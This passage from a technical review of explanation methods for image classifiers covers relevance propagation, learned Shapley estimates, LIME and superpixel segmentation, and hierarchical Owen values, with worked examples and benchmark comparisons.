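- For the softmax, with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, the relevance passed to input i is $x_i\,(R_i-s_i\sum_j R_j)$, where the R on the right belong to the outputs. Some relevance disappears here. Softmax outputs n equal weights even if all its inputs are zero, so the inputs can't explain everything.
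- Normalisation layers pass relevance through unchanged, because a linear approximation at the actual input would absorb nearly all of it.

Achtibat and colleagues also compared the two orders of removal on ViT-B/16, though on a different scale from Su and Luo. AttnLRP scored 6.19, KernelSHAP 4.71, rollout 1.31 and a random ranking 0.01. The new attention rules explain little of this lead. An older propagation method scored 2.53 originally and 6.06 after the team added the γ-rule, which gives positive contributions extra weight in linear layers to reduce noise. Achtibat and colleagues note that tuning γ remains crucial for vision transformers.

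Position encodings cause another gap. A token is the sum of a patch part and a position part, so some of its relevance may belong to the patch's location and can't be assigned to any pixel. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier propagation methods for transformers ignore the position part, which breaks the rule that total relevance should stay constant.

Hierarchical transformers such as Swin add a further step. Between stages, they join each 2 by 2 block of neighbouring tokens into one long vector and project it to a single new token. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, supply a rule for this merging. If $a_p$ is entry p of the long vector, $W_{op}$ its weight for output o, and $W^+$ the weight with negative values set to zero, then

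$$R_p=\sum_o\frac{a_p\,W_{op}^{+}}{\sum_q a_q\,W_{oq}^{+}+\varepsilon}\,R_o.$$

Suppose four tokens of one number each contribute 1, 1, −1 and 0 to a merged token with relevance 1. The rule gives them 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which removes the third token's evidence against the class. In practice HiLRP uses a softer version that adds a quarter of each positive weight to the ordinary weights. That gives 0.83, 0.83, −0.67 and 0, which also sum to 1.

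Without rules for merging and similar steps, AttnLRP's pixel scores added up to 308% of the class score on Swin-B and to zero on four other hierarchical networks. The maps still usually peaked on the object, so looking at them would not have revealed the fault. HiLRP's pixel scores added up to 77% of the class score on Swin-B but only 13% to 38% on the other four. Nishankar and colleagues show that HiLRP's token scores add up to exactly the class score, and they attribute the loss at the pixel level to the γ-rule in the first layers. Readers therefore can't treat a HiLRP pixel score as a share of the prediction, at least on those four networks.

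In another test, HiLRP's maps moved with the picture when it was shifted by multiples of Swin's attention window. The rank correlation was about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. These shifts keep the patch grid aligned, so the result doesn't cover a shift of half a patch.

### Learned Shapley estimates

ViT Shapley, a method by Covert and colleagues, trains a second network to output the Shapley values of all 196 patches in one run. The method has two training stages.

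The first adapts the classifier to missing patches. To hide a patch, they set its attention scores to a large negative number before the softmax, which reduces its weight to almost zero. Without adaptation, predictions stayed close to the originals while less than a quarter of the patches were missing, then drifted away. So they fine-tuned a copy of the classifier to reproduce the original's full-picture prediction from random subsets of patches. Replacing patches with zeros worked about as well after the same fine-tuning, so the training matters more here than how patches are hidden.

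The ideal copy outputs the average full-picture prediction given the visible patches. This makes it a form of conditional removal, so patches showing a dog can get credit for making snow more likely, as in the husky example.

In the second stage, the explainer learns scores $\phi_i$ that predict the adapted classifier's output v(S) for random subsets. Its loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

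where the scores must sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. The probability of drawing a subset is proportional to $(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|-1)!$, so a subset of one patch comes up about 49 times as often as a subset of 98.

The dog and the lawn show why no one has to supply correct Shapley values. The dog alone adds 0.55, the lawn alone adds 0.10, and the scores must sum to 0.85. The two scores closest to 0.55 and 0.10 that meet this condition are 0.65 and 0.20, exactly the Shapley values. Covert and colleagues prove that the average error for n patches is at most

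$$\sqrt{2H_{n-1}\,(\mathcal L-\mathcal L^*)},$$

where $\mathcal L^*$ is the loss of the exact values and $H_{n-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}$, about 5.9 for 196 patches. This is an average over pictures, so the map for one picture can be much worse.

They tested the method on 1,000 pictures from Imagenette:

| Method | Insertion, true class | Deletion, true class | Insertion, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
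| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.093 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.023 |
| Occlusion of single patches | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.013 |
| Older relevance propagation | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.004 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.962 | 0.793 | – |
| Attention rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | – |
| Random ranking | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.005 |

Rollout did worse than chance on insertion. Occluding single patches barely beat chance on deletion, probably because the objects are large and the adapted classifier tolerates missing patches.

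The tests favour ViT Shapley somewhat because they use the adapted classifier whose outputs ViT Shapley learned to predict. When Covert and colleagues retrained the classifier on masked images, several other methods did better on deletion. They suspected that the positions of the missing patches revealed the class. After they removed the position encodings, ViT Shapley again did best when few patches were missing.

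Its accuracy matched that of KernelSHAP with about 120,000 classifier runs. But it needs training for each dataset, and Su and Luo report a training time of 19 hours for Imagenette's ten classes. They left it out of their 1,000-class comparison because it did not scale to that many classes.

### Reusing computation in 3D scans

Another way to reduce computation is to reuse earlier results. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* explains nnU-Net, a network that processes a scan in overlapping blocks and merges the results. The units are organs or small pieces of tissue, which may span several blocks. The method first limits the analysis to a chosen region and the surrounding tissue that can affect it. It then stores the network's output for every intact block and, for each subset of units, recomputes only the blocks that have changed.

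If a share h of the blocks can be reused, the ideal speed-up is 1/(1 − h). The measured savings were 15% to 30%. They weren't larger because the subsets were random. If each unit has a 50% chance of being removed, a block that overlaps ten units stays intact in about one in 1,000 subsets.

Choosing fewer units can save more computation. The experiments used 2,000 subsets for several hundred small cells and 1,000 for about nine organs. Nine organs have only 512 subsets, so running all of them would give exact Shapley values with about half as many model runs.

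### What a late token represents

In the rollout example, half of patch a's token came from patch b after a single layer. Tokens keep mixing in later layers, so a late token's score may not reflect the pixels at its position. A token over blank sky may carry information about the dog, which also affects Grad-CAM when it is applied to a late layer. Hiding the sky in the original picture can therefore give a different result from deleting its token in layer 10. A claim about pixels requires either changing the input image or running the backward pass all the way to it.

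In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that large vision transformers turn a small share of tokens, usually over uninformative background, into vectors about ten times as long as the rest. These tokens retain less information about their own patches and more about the whole picture. In an attention map they appear as bright spots on empty sky or wall, which a reader could mistake for a sign that the model is using a shortcut. Achtibat and colleagues mention that filtering out unusually strong activations makes rollout less noisy, but it could also remove real signal.

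To fix this, Darcet and colleagues train the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and provide storage space. The high-norm background tokens then disappear. Registers have no place on the heat map, so any score a method gives them should be reported separately, as should the class token's share. In a network without registers, a quick check is to cover the patch under a bright spot. If the class score hardly changes, the spot probably marks storage.

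### Choosing patches as a group

To avoid choosing high-scoring patches that duplicate one another, MoXI, the method in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, builds a set one patch at a time. It starts with the patch that gives the highest class score alone, then repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most. The gain from adding b to a set S is the effect of b alone plus its interaction with S:

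$$v(S\cup\{b\})-v(S)=\bigl[v(\{b\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\bigl[v(S\cup\{b\})-v(S)-v(\{b\})+v(\varnothing)\bigr].$$

In the earlier example of duplicate pixels a and b and a separate pixel d, the method chooses a and then d, because b's interaction with a is −0.6 and so b adds nothing. Ranking all 196 patches takes 19,306 runs, and finding the first eight takes 1,540.

The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that a small vision transformer classified correctly. With only about eight patches (4%) visible, the transformer's accuracy was 90% when MoXI chose the patches, 25% when they were the ones with the highest Shapley values, 4% with rollout and 2% with Grad-CAM. In a picture of a duck on the sea, the other methods chose only patches of the duck, while MoXI also chose some patches of water.

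This comparison is not fully independent, because MoXI directly maximises the quantity that the insertion test measures. The eight patches are enough to produce the class on an otherwise empty picture, but the classifier may have relied on something else in the full picture. Choosing one patch at a time can also miss a pair that works only together, because the first step has no reason to favour either patch if neither has any effect alone.

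### Superpixels as tokens

Another solution to the alignment problem is to use superpixels as the network's tokens. Aasan, Kolbjørnsen and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers this way in *A Spitting Image*. Their superpixel algorithm starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges similar neighbours. Four rounds give about as many regions as a grid of 16 by 16 patches.

The regions differ in shape and size, but the network needs vectors of equal length. The method therefore resizes each region's bounding box to a fixed square, blanks out pixels from other regions, and adds summaries of the region's position, shape and texture. With the texture summary, classification accuracy was comparable to accuracy with square patches, though square patches did better on CIFAR-100, whose small pictures look blocky when enlarged.

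To test faithfulness, Aasan and colleagues compared maps from each network's attention with LIME maps based on separately computed superpixels. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is how much the prediction falls when the top-ranked regions are removed. The attention maps were less faithful than LIME for the networks with square tokens, but scored higher than LIME on comprehensiveness for the superpixel network. A network with random, irregular tokens showed no such gain, so following the picture's edges seems to matter more than irregular shape.

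The advantage over LIME was statistically very clear (t = 6.54) but small, at most about 0.06 standard deviations given the nearly 50,000 degrees of freedom. An existing classifier can't just switch to these tokens, because networks trained on square patches performed poorly when given superpixels. Superpixels can still help explain such a classifier if someone covers and scores them in the input image, which leaves the classifier's own tokens unchanged.

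## Superpixels and other segmented regions

Covering and scoring superpixels works with any image classifier, but it first requires choosing an algorithm to draw them. The usual algorithms group pixels only by colour and position, so a given picture and settings produce the same regions for every classifier.

### SLIC and quickshift

SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) is a form of k-means, a method that sorts points into K clusters. It describes each pixel by five numbers, three for colour and two for position:

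1. Place K centres on a regular grid. In a picture with N pixels, they are about $S=\sqrt{N/K}$ pixels apart.
2. Assign each pixel to the closest of the nearby centres.
3. Move each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres settle, then merge stray fragments into neighbouring regions.

The distance in step 2 combines the difference in colour, $d_c$, with the distance in pixels, $d_s$:

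$$D=\sqrt{d_c^2+m^2\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2}.$$

The setting m is called compactness. For 49 superpixels in a picture 224 pixels wide, S is 32. Suppose a pixel is 16 pixels from centre A with a colour difference of 20, and 24 pixels from centre B with a colour difference of 5. With m = 10, the distances are 20.6 to A and 9.0 to B, so the pixel joins B, which is closer in colour. With m = 40, they are 28.3 and 30.4, so it joins A, which is closer in position. As compactness increases, the regions change from ragged shapes that follow edges to shapes that are almost square.

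Even at moderate compactness, SLIC divides large plain areas arbitrarily. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) shows an image of a ship on open water in which SLIC cuts the sea into a rough grid.

Quickshift uses the same five dimensions. It estimates the density of pixels around each pixel, links each pixel to its nearest neighbour of higher density, and cuts any link longer than a set limit. Pixels that remain linked form a region. The user sets the width of the density estimate, the longest link and the balance between colour and position, but can't set the number of regions directly. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports an average of about 60 regions per picture on ImageNet.

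### LIME step by step

LIME is the best-known method that scores superpixels. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into d superpixels with quickshift.
2. Draw 1,000 random masks, each of which keeps every superpixel with probability 1/2.
3. For each mask, fill the removed superpixels with their own mean colour and run the classifier.
4. Weight each mask by its similarity to the intact picture. A mask that keeps a fraction q of the superpixels gets the weight

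$$\pi=\exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt q)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),\qquad \nu=0.25.$$

5. Fit a linear model to the outputs $y_i$, where $z_{ij}$ is 1 if mask i keeps superpixel j and 0 otherwise:

$$\min_{\beta}\;\sum_i \pi_i\Bigl(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_j z_{ij}\Bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2.$$

6. Highlight the superpixels with the five largest positive coefficients.

The last term in step 5 discourages large coefficients. With λ = 1 and 1,000 masks it has little effect.

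LIME's explanations are meant to be local, but the masked pictures are far from the original. With 60 superpixels, the probability that a mask keeps at least 54 of them is about 5 × 10^-11. The weights can't correct for this, because they apply only to masks that LIME has drawn. A mask that keeps half the picture still has a weight of 0.50, so LIME mostly describes how the classifier responds to half-covered pictures.

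The default fill, a superpixel's mean colour, is also a weak baseline, because segmentation algorithms look for regions of uniform colour and replacing such a region with its mean changes little. For a linear classifier, Garreau and Mardaoui proved that a superpixel's score is the sum of its pixels' scores $w_i(x_i-b_i)$, given earlier, with the fill as the baseline. If all the weights in a superpixel are equal, this sum is zero under the default fill. A lawn would therefore score zero even if the classifier recognised lawns by their average greenness. Using a fixed colour that differs from the lawn's avoids this.

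### Joint need and redundancy

Suppose a picture has two superpixels, A and B, and LIME tries all four masks with equal weights. In one case the classifier needs both superpixels, and in the other either is enough.

| Classifier | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Slopes for A and B | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | −1/4 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/4 |

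The slope for A is the average output with A minus the average without it. This is 1/2 in both cases: 1/2 − 0 in the first and 1 − 1/2 in the second. Only the intercepts differ, and a heat map doesn't show them, so the two maps are identical. The quality of the fit doesn't distinguish the cases either, because the linear model explains two thirds of the variance in both. The Shapley values are also 1/2 and 1/2 in both cases.

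Two more runs for each superpixel can distinguish the cases. If the classifier requires both superpixels, removing A from the full image lowers the output by 1, and adding A to the baseline changes nothing. If either superpixel is enough, removing A from the full image changes nothing, and adding it to the baseline raises the output by 1.

The linear model's prediction for the intact picture also hints at which case applies. The true output is 1 in both cases, but the linear model predicts 3/4 when both regions are needed and 5/4 when either is enough. Real fits can overshoot by more. *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Shi, Zhang and Fan, 2020) lists LIME's predictions for six photographs, and five are too high. For a chameleon, LIME predicted a probability of 1.63 when the network's was 0.99. Redundant regions would produce this pattern,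 but other kinds of curvature could too.

### What LIME converges to

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients approach fixed values as the number of masks grows, and derived a formula for them. If all masks have equal weight, the limit is

$$\beta_j=2\bigl(\mathbb E[f(x)\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb E[f(x)]\bigr).$$

The coefficient for superpixel j equals the model's average output with the superpixel minus its average output without it, which is the superpixel's Banzhaf value. Unlike Shapley values, the coefficients therefore need not add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the picture and on the baseline.

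They also studied a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets 1 and the others get 0. If it spans p superpixels, each of those gets about $1/2^{p-1}$. Tests on a handwritten digit agreed with the theory.

| Superpixels needed | LIME, each | LIME, total | Shapley, each | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
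| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1% |

The last column follows from the same formula and equals $p/(2^p-1)$. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the credit as evenly divided, but the total credit also shrinks quickly once the shape covers more than two superpixels, so a finer segmentation can make an essential object look unimportant. The scores are the same if any one of the p superpixels is enough on its own.

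The position of a single boundary can matter as much. If a few pixels of the shape fall into a neighbouring superpixel, the two superpixels' scores change from 1 and 0 to 1/2 and 1/2, even if the neighbour is almost all background.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which applies LIME to as many as 150 SLIC superpixels per picture, argues that the coefficients can't count as explanations if the linear model fits poorly. A low share of explained variance is at least a warning of this, but LIME's highlighted picture doesn't show the fit, so it should be reported separately.

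For smooth classifiers, Garreau and Mardaoui connected LIME to the pooled pixel scores described earlier. When they replaced the classifier with a linear approximation, LIME's coefficients became the sums of integrated gradients over each superpixel. They then compared the top five superpixels from both methods, dividing the number in both lists by the number in at least one. This overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, a larger network. Random choices would give 0.05. On InceptionV3 the lists shared two or three of their five superpixels, so summing integrated gradients, the faster method, gives a rough preview of LIME but can't replace it.

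### Differences between runs

The convergence theorem requires too many masks to be useful in practice. The number grows with $d^7e^{4/\nu^2}$, which is about 10^40 for d = 60 superpixels and the default ν. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the bound is poor when d is large or ν is small. Garreau and von Luxburg had already shown in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) that badly chosen settings can make LIME miss important features in non-image data.

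LIME's variation between runs depends on how well its linear model fits. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, each coefficient from 1,000 equally weighted masks has a standard error of about 0.013. If the true coefficients of the fifth- and sixth-ranked superpixels differ by 0.01, LIME will put them in the wrong order in about 29% of runs, and the highlighted regions will change.

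Rare combinations cause larger changes. If the classifier needs ten particular superpixels, only one mask in 1,024 keeps them all. About 38% of runs contain no such mask, and in those runs every coefficient is zero.

*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites three sources of uncertainty in LIME: random sampling, the choice of how close the samples should be, and differences between the data points being explained. Fixing the random seed hides the uncertainty from sampling but doesn't reduce it. Running LIME with several seeds and reporting the spread of scores is more informative, and repeating it with a second segmentation shows which scores depend on the superpixel boundaries.

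Shi and colleagues replaced random sampling with a fixed list of connected sets of superpixels. The list contains each superpixel on its own, every touching pair, and every trio in which all three touch one another. With 60 superpixels, there are at most about 400 such sets. Because the list is fixed, repeated runs on the same segmentation give the same answer. On the six photographs, the method took about half as long as LIME.

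The linear model explained 89% to 99% of the variance, compared with 35% to 74% for LIME. These figures are not directly comparable, because the linear model was fitted to small connected sets of regions and LIME to random halves of a picture. Because the sets must be connected, two distant regions, such as a dog and a ball across the lawn, never form a pair.

In a bachelor's thesis at Masaryk University, Halmazňa searches for the connected set of superpixels that most strongly influences the output. The search matched or beat established methods on faithfulness, and none of those methods guarantees a connected region. Connected regions are easier to read, but a classifier's evidence may lie in separate parts of the image. *A Faithful and Stable Explanation Method for Image Classification* (2025) reports that a version of LIME that uses concepts has better stability and fidelity than the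 original.

### Segmentation against the scoring rule

Methods such as LIME and RISE differ in several ways at once, so comparing them whole doesn't reveal which part makes one better. Pihlgren and Främling took them apart and tested more than 300 combinations on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three convolutional networks, which took close to a billion runs. They varied five things:

- Regions: a 7 by 7 grid, or SLIC with 49 centres.
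- Smoothing: two ways of fading the edges of a removed region, one of which works only on grids.
- Masks: remove one region, keep one region, remove each region with probability 1/2, or start with the smallest and largest sets as KernelSHAP does.
- Scoring rule: the average fall in output when a region is absent (prediction difference analysis, PDA), the average output when it is present (RISE), an unweighted linear fit (LIME), or the weighted fit of KernelSHAP. A fifth rule worked with only two of the mask types.
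- Resolution: one score per region, or a score for each pixel that blends the scores of nearby regions.

They measured the symmetric relevance gain, here in percent, where higher is better. These averages cover all mask types and use the same smoothing:

| Regions and resolution | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, per region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| SLIC, per region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
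| Grid, per pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, per pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

With one score per region, switching from the grid to SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points, about twice the gap between the best and worst rules. With blended pixel scores, SLIC adds only 1.0 to 1.6 points, and the rules differ by 1.2 to 1.3. So their conclusion that segmentation matters more than the rule holds clearly only for region scores. Blending adds 1.6 to 2.1 points on the grid but only 0.5 to 0.8 on SLIC, perhaps because it partly corrects for badly placed boundaries. The two kinds of smoothing gave almost the same results on the grid.

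The choice of masks mattered far more than any of these:

| Masks | Runs per picture | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| Random | 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| Random | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| Smallest and largest sets first | 4,000 or 8,000 | 14.7 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 17.8 |
| Remove one region | 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
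| Keep one region | 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

LIME and SHAP do badly with 50 random masks because the linear model has 50 unknowns (49 slopes and an intercept), so it can fit the 50 outputs almost exactly, including their noise. The rule matters when there are few runs, but the averages in the first table don't show this.

The differences between rules are small partly because three of them approach the same ranking of regions as the number of random masks grows. Write $\beta_j$ for the average output with region j minus the average without it, and E for the overall average. RISE's score tends to $E+\beta_j/2$, PDA's tends to a constant plus $\beta_j/2$, and the unweighted linear fit's tends to $\beta_j$. All three limits increase with $\beta_j$, so only SHAP's ranking could have differed in the long run.

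The test may also favour random masks because it covers the picture in ten equal steps, which leaves most of its pictures partly covered. By contrast, when sampling starts with the smallest and largest sets, even 8,000 masks only include sets that keep or remove at most three of the 49 regions. Pihlgren and Främling used the mean colour as the baseline for every combination, so their study can't compare the effect of segmentation with that of the fill.

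### Grouping superpixels by correlation

CorrSHAP, described in *Towards Explainable Image Classification* (Hasić, 2025), speeds up Shapley estimates by limiting which superpixels it combines. It turns each superpixel's contents into a vector, subtracts the mean, and measures the cosine similarity between every pair. For each superpixel, it then tests all combinations of that superpixel and those whose similarity to it exceeds a threshold in absolute value. A superpixel with four such partners needs 32 combinations, whereas testing every combination of 60 superpixels would take about 10^18.

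CorrSHAP's weakness is that similar colours don't imply an interaction in the classifier. A dog and its lead may look nothing alike but affect the classifier's score only when both are present. If CorrSHAP never varies them jointly, it gives each a score of 1 when the other stays in the picture and 0 when it doesn't, although the Shapley value of each is 1/2.

Hasić compared CorrSHAP with ordinary Monte Carlo sampling of Shapley values. The table gives insertion AUCs in percent:

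| Network | Quickshift, CorrSHAP | Quickshift, Monte Carlo | SLIC, CorrSHAP | SLIC, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 78.1 | 77.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 60.2 | 61.6 | 54.7 | 55.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 81.2 | 80.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.8 | 81.8 | 76.4 | 76.8 |

*Superpixel Correlation for Explainable Image Classification*, the full paper on CorrSHAP, reports in its abstract that the method is 55 times faster than Monte Carlo sampling and more faithful. In Hasić's results, the speed-up is 55-fold in the best of eight cases and 18- to 47-fold in the others. CorrSHAP has the better insertion AUC in three cases and the better deletion AUC in four. It is therefore much faster and about equally faithful on these tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues mention a related approach that groups superpixels by affinity.

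The same table provides a later check on Pihlgren and Främling. Changing the estimator moves the insertion AUC by at most 1.4 points, while changing the segmentation algorithm moves it by 1.4 to 6.2. The deletion results are less consistent, since the estimator mattered more than the segmentation algorithm for MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50. Region size may account for part of the difference, but Hasić doesn't report how many regions each algorithm produced.

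### Regions from segmentation models

A superpixel often covers only part of an object. Explain Any Concept avoids this by taking its regions from Segment Anything. It estimates each region's Shapley value by sampling, and saves time by evaluating the samples on a simpler model that approximates the classifier. DSEG-LIME similarly replaces LIME's superpixels with regions from a segmentation model.

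Any Segment Explanation (ASE), a method by Hasić, needs neither sampling nor a stand-in. It combines regions from two versions of Segment Anything, puts everything they miss into one leftover region, and scores region i by

$$s_i=\bigl[v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\bigr].$$

For the dog and the lawn, this gives 0.55 + 0.75 = 1.30 and 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40, twice their Shapley values. This match holds for two regions but can fail for more. If the classifier needs any two of three regions, both brackets are zero for every region, although each region has a Shapley value of 1/3. Reporting the brackets separately would distinguish regions that the classifier needs together from regions that can substitute for each other, which their sum can't do.

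Hasić tested ASE on 10,000 ImageNet images and took the other methods' results from the earlier work on Explain Any Concept. The table gives insertion and deletion AUCs in percent.

| Network | ASE | Explain Any Concept | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.1 / 9.0 | 83.4 / 23.8 | 76.6 / 25.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 90.7 / 6.6 | 74.7 / 6.0 | 61.3 / 7.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.9 / 6.2 | 89.6 / 17.3 | 76.2 / 19.3 |
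| ResNet-18 | 78.0 / 2.6 | 73.6 / 6.6 | 50.6 / 6.8 |

ASE does best except on deletion for MobileNetV2. It took 1.6 seconds per picture, compared with 60 for Explain Any Concept. But the three methods differ in their scoring rules as well as their regions, so the table doesn't show how much the object-shaped regions contribute. Most ImageNet pictures also centre on the labelled object, which favours regions drawn around objects.

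The main objection to using a segmentation model is that it draws boundaries where people would, while the classifier may rely on something else. If a network recognises zebras by their stripes alone, the zebra region still gets nearly all the credit, and a reader may conclude that the network recognises the animal's shape. Shuffling small patches within the region would test this, because it keeps much of the texture and destroys the shape. In the background, if the segmentation model leaves snow, sky and trees in the leftover region, one score covers all three. Removing an object also leaves a hole with the object's outline, as described earlier for grey cut-outs.

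Boubekki and colleagues derive regions from the classifier. They take feature maps from several layers and enlarge them to the size of the picture, which gives each pixel a list of activations, then group the pixels with k-means. In a picture of a person beside a car, SLIC isolated parts of the person, while a network trained on ten classes, none of them human, produced regions that joined the person to the car's wheels. When they clustered the features of all the bird pictures together, one cluster contained heads, tails and eyes, but also a watermark, which a model of human object boundaries could easily have missed.

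The paper concludes that the network doesn't treat the person as relevant, but this goes further than the evidence, because the person got a separate region with ten clusters instead of five. The regions also change with k-means' random initialization. More fundamentally, similar activations show which parts of the image the network represents similarly, and it may not use all of them for the class in question. Testing whether a region is relevant still requires removing it and running the classifier again.

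Ordinary superpixels can also be linked to named parts of a scene. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, uses example pictures to find the superpixels most associated with a concept such as "grassland", and measures how much they overlap with the superpixels that matter for "cow". Naming the concepts also allows comparison between pictures. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that a superpixel in one picture has no counterpart in another, so superpixel scores can't simply be averaged over a class.

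### Searching for sets of regions

Separate scores may miss regions that work only in combination, however someone draws them. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* therefore searches directly for a small set that produces the class on its own. Its method, TRACE, divides the picture into 64 superpixels and looks for the best eight:

1. Draw 32 random sets of eight superpixels and run the classifier on each.
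2. Keep the seven sets with the highest class scores.
3. Make the superpixels in those sets more likely in the next draw.
4. After five rounds, return the best set found.

The 64 superpixels form about 4.4 billion sets of eight, and the search tries at most 160 of them, so it may miss the best one. To rank all 64, the method orders the set it found, keeps the most useful part, and adds the other superpixels one at a time, as MoXI does with patches.

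On pictures that a ResNet-101 classified correctly, adding superpixels one at a time from the beginning gave an insertion AUC of 0.841, and starting with TRACE raised it to 0.848. Starting with TRACE also raised the deletion AUC, where lower is better, from 0.130 to 0.142. On CLIP RN101, a network trained on pictures with captions, insertion improved from 0.668 to 0.685 and deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072. The search rewards sets of superpixels that are enough for the class, and when evidence is redundant, removing one such set can leave another that is also enough.

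Larger groups sometimes worked better. Starting from pairs of coarse regions gave the best insertion AUC on CLIP RN101 (0.704) but did slightly worse than the plain search on ResNet-101. All these experiments began with the same kind of superpixels, so they don't compare segmentation algorithms.

A single ranking of superpixels may not give the best set of every size, because the best set of four needn't be part of the best set of eight. On 100 pictures, only 43% of the first four superpixels found in a search for eight were also found in a search for four, though chance in the search accounts for some of the mismatch.

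## Hierarchies of regions

LIME and most other superpixel methods fix their regions before scoring them. If the segmentation puts a dog's hind legs in the same region as the grass, the legs and the grass share one score, and more classifier runs only make that score more precise. A finer segmentation might separate them, but it needs more runs and divides the credit among more regions. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of brain scans in which LIME did worse because its segments had no medical meaning.

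A hierarchy of regions is a tree with the whole picture at the top. Each region splits into smaller ones, down to single pixels if necessary, so nobody has to choose one region size in advance. A method can score the large regions first and use its remaining runs inside those that matter. Suppose all the evidence lies in one 14-by-14-pixel cell of a picture 224 pixels wide. Covering every such cell in turn takes 256 runs. A method that splits the picture into quadrants, tests all 16 subsets of them, and repeats this inside the quadrant that matters reaches the cell in four rounds, or 64 runs.

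The shape of the tree is still a choice, and it determines which combinations of regions the classifier ever sees.

### The Owen value

The usual way to score a tree is the Owen value, the version of the Shapley value for grouped units. It averages a unit's marginal contribution over only the orders in which each group's members appear consecutively.

In an example with three units, a, b and c, a and b belong together and c stands alone. The output is 1 if c is present along with at least one of a and b, and 0 otherwise.

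| Order of arrival | Unit that raises the output to 1 | Are a and b adjacent? |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | c | Yes |
| b, a, c | c | Yes |
| c, a, b | a | Yes |
| c, b, a | b | Yes |
| a, c, b | c | No |
| b, c, a | c | No |

The Shapley value uses all six orders and gives 1/6 to a, 1/6 to b and 2/3 to c. The Owen value uses the first four and gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The pair and c now get equal totals, which makes sense because the classifier needs both.

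A bad grouping can distort the attributions. If a and c form the group and b stands alone, the Owen values are 1/4 for a, 0 for b and 3/4 for c, even though the classifier treats a and b identically. The calculation adds b only when a and c are both absent or both present, so b never changes the output.

For m groups, with unit i in group $T_j$ of $t_j$ units, the formula is

$$\Omega_i=\sum_{H\subseteq M\setminus\{j\}}\;\sum_{S\subseteq T_j\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{m\binom{m-1}{|H|}}\cdot\frac{1}{t_j\binom{t_j-1}{|S|}}\;\Delta_i(Q_H\cup S).$$

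M is the set of groups, H contains the other groups already present, $Q_H$ contains all their units, and S contains the members of i's own group already present. The two fractions are Shapley weights, one for the groups and one for the units inside i's group. Rashid and colleagues give an example with six players in groups of two, three and one. For a player in the group of two, the Shapley value averages 32 marginal contributions and the Owen value averages eight. The formula works for any grouping, including colour channels grouped by pixel.

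### Half with the sibling, half without

In a binary tree, each region T splits into two siblings, $T_1$ and $T_2$. Rashid and colleagues derive a recursion for this case, which they had not found in the literature. For a pixel i in $T_1$, and a set Q of pixels outside T that are already visible,

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1).$$

The score is the average of the scores with the sibling present and with it absent. If T is not split further, each of its pixels gets an equal share of $v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)$. The calculation starts with T as the whole picture and Q empty.

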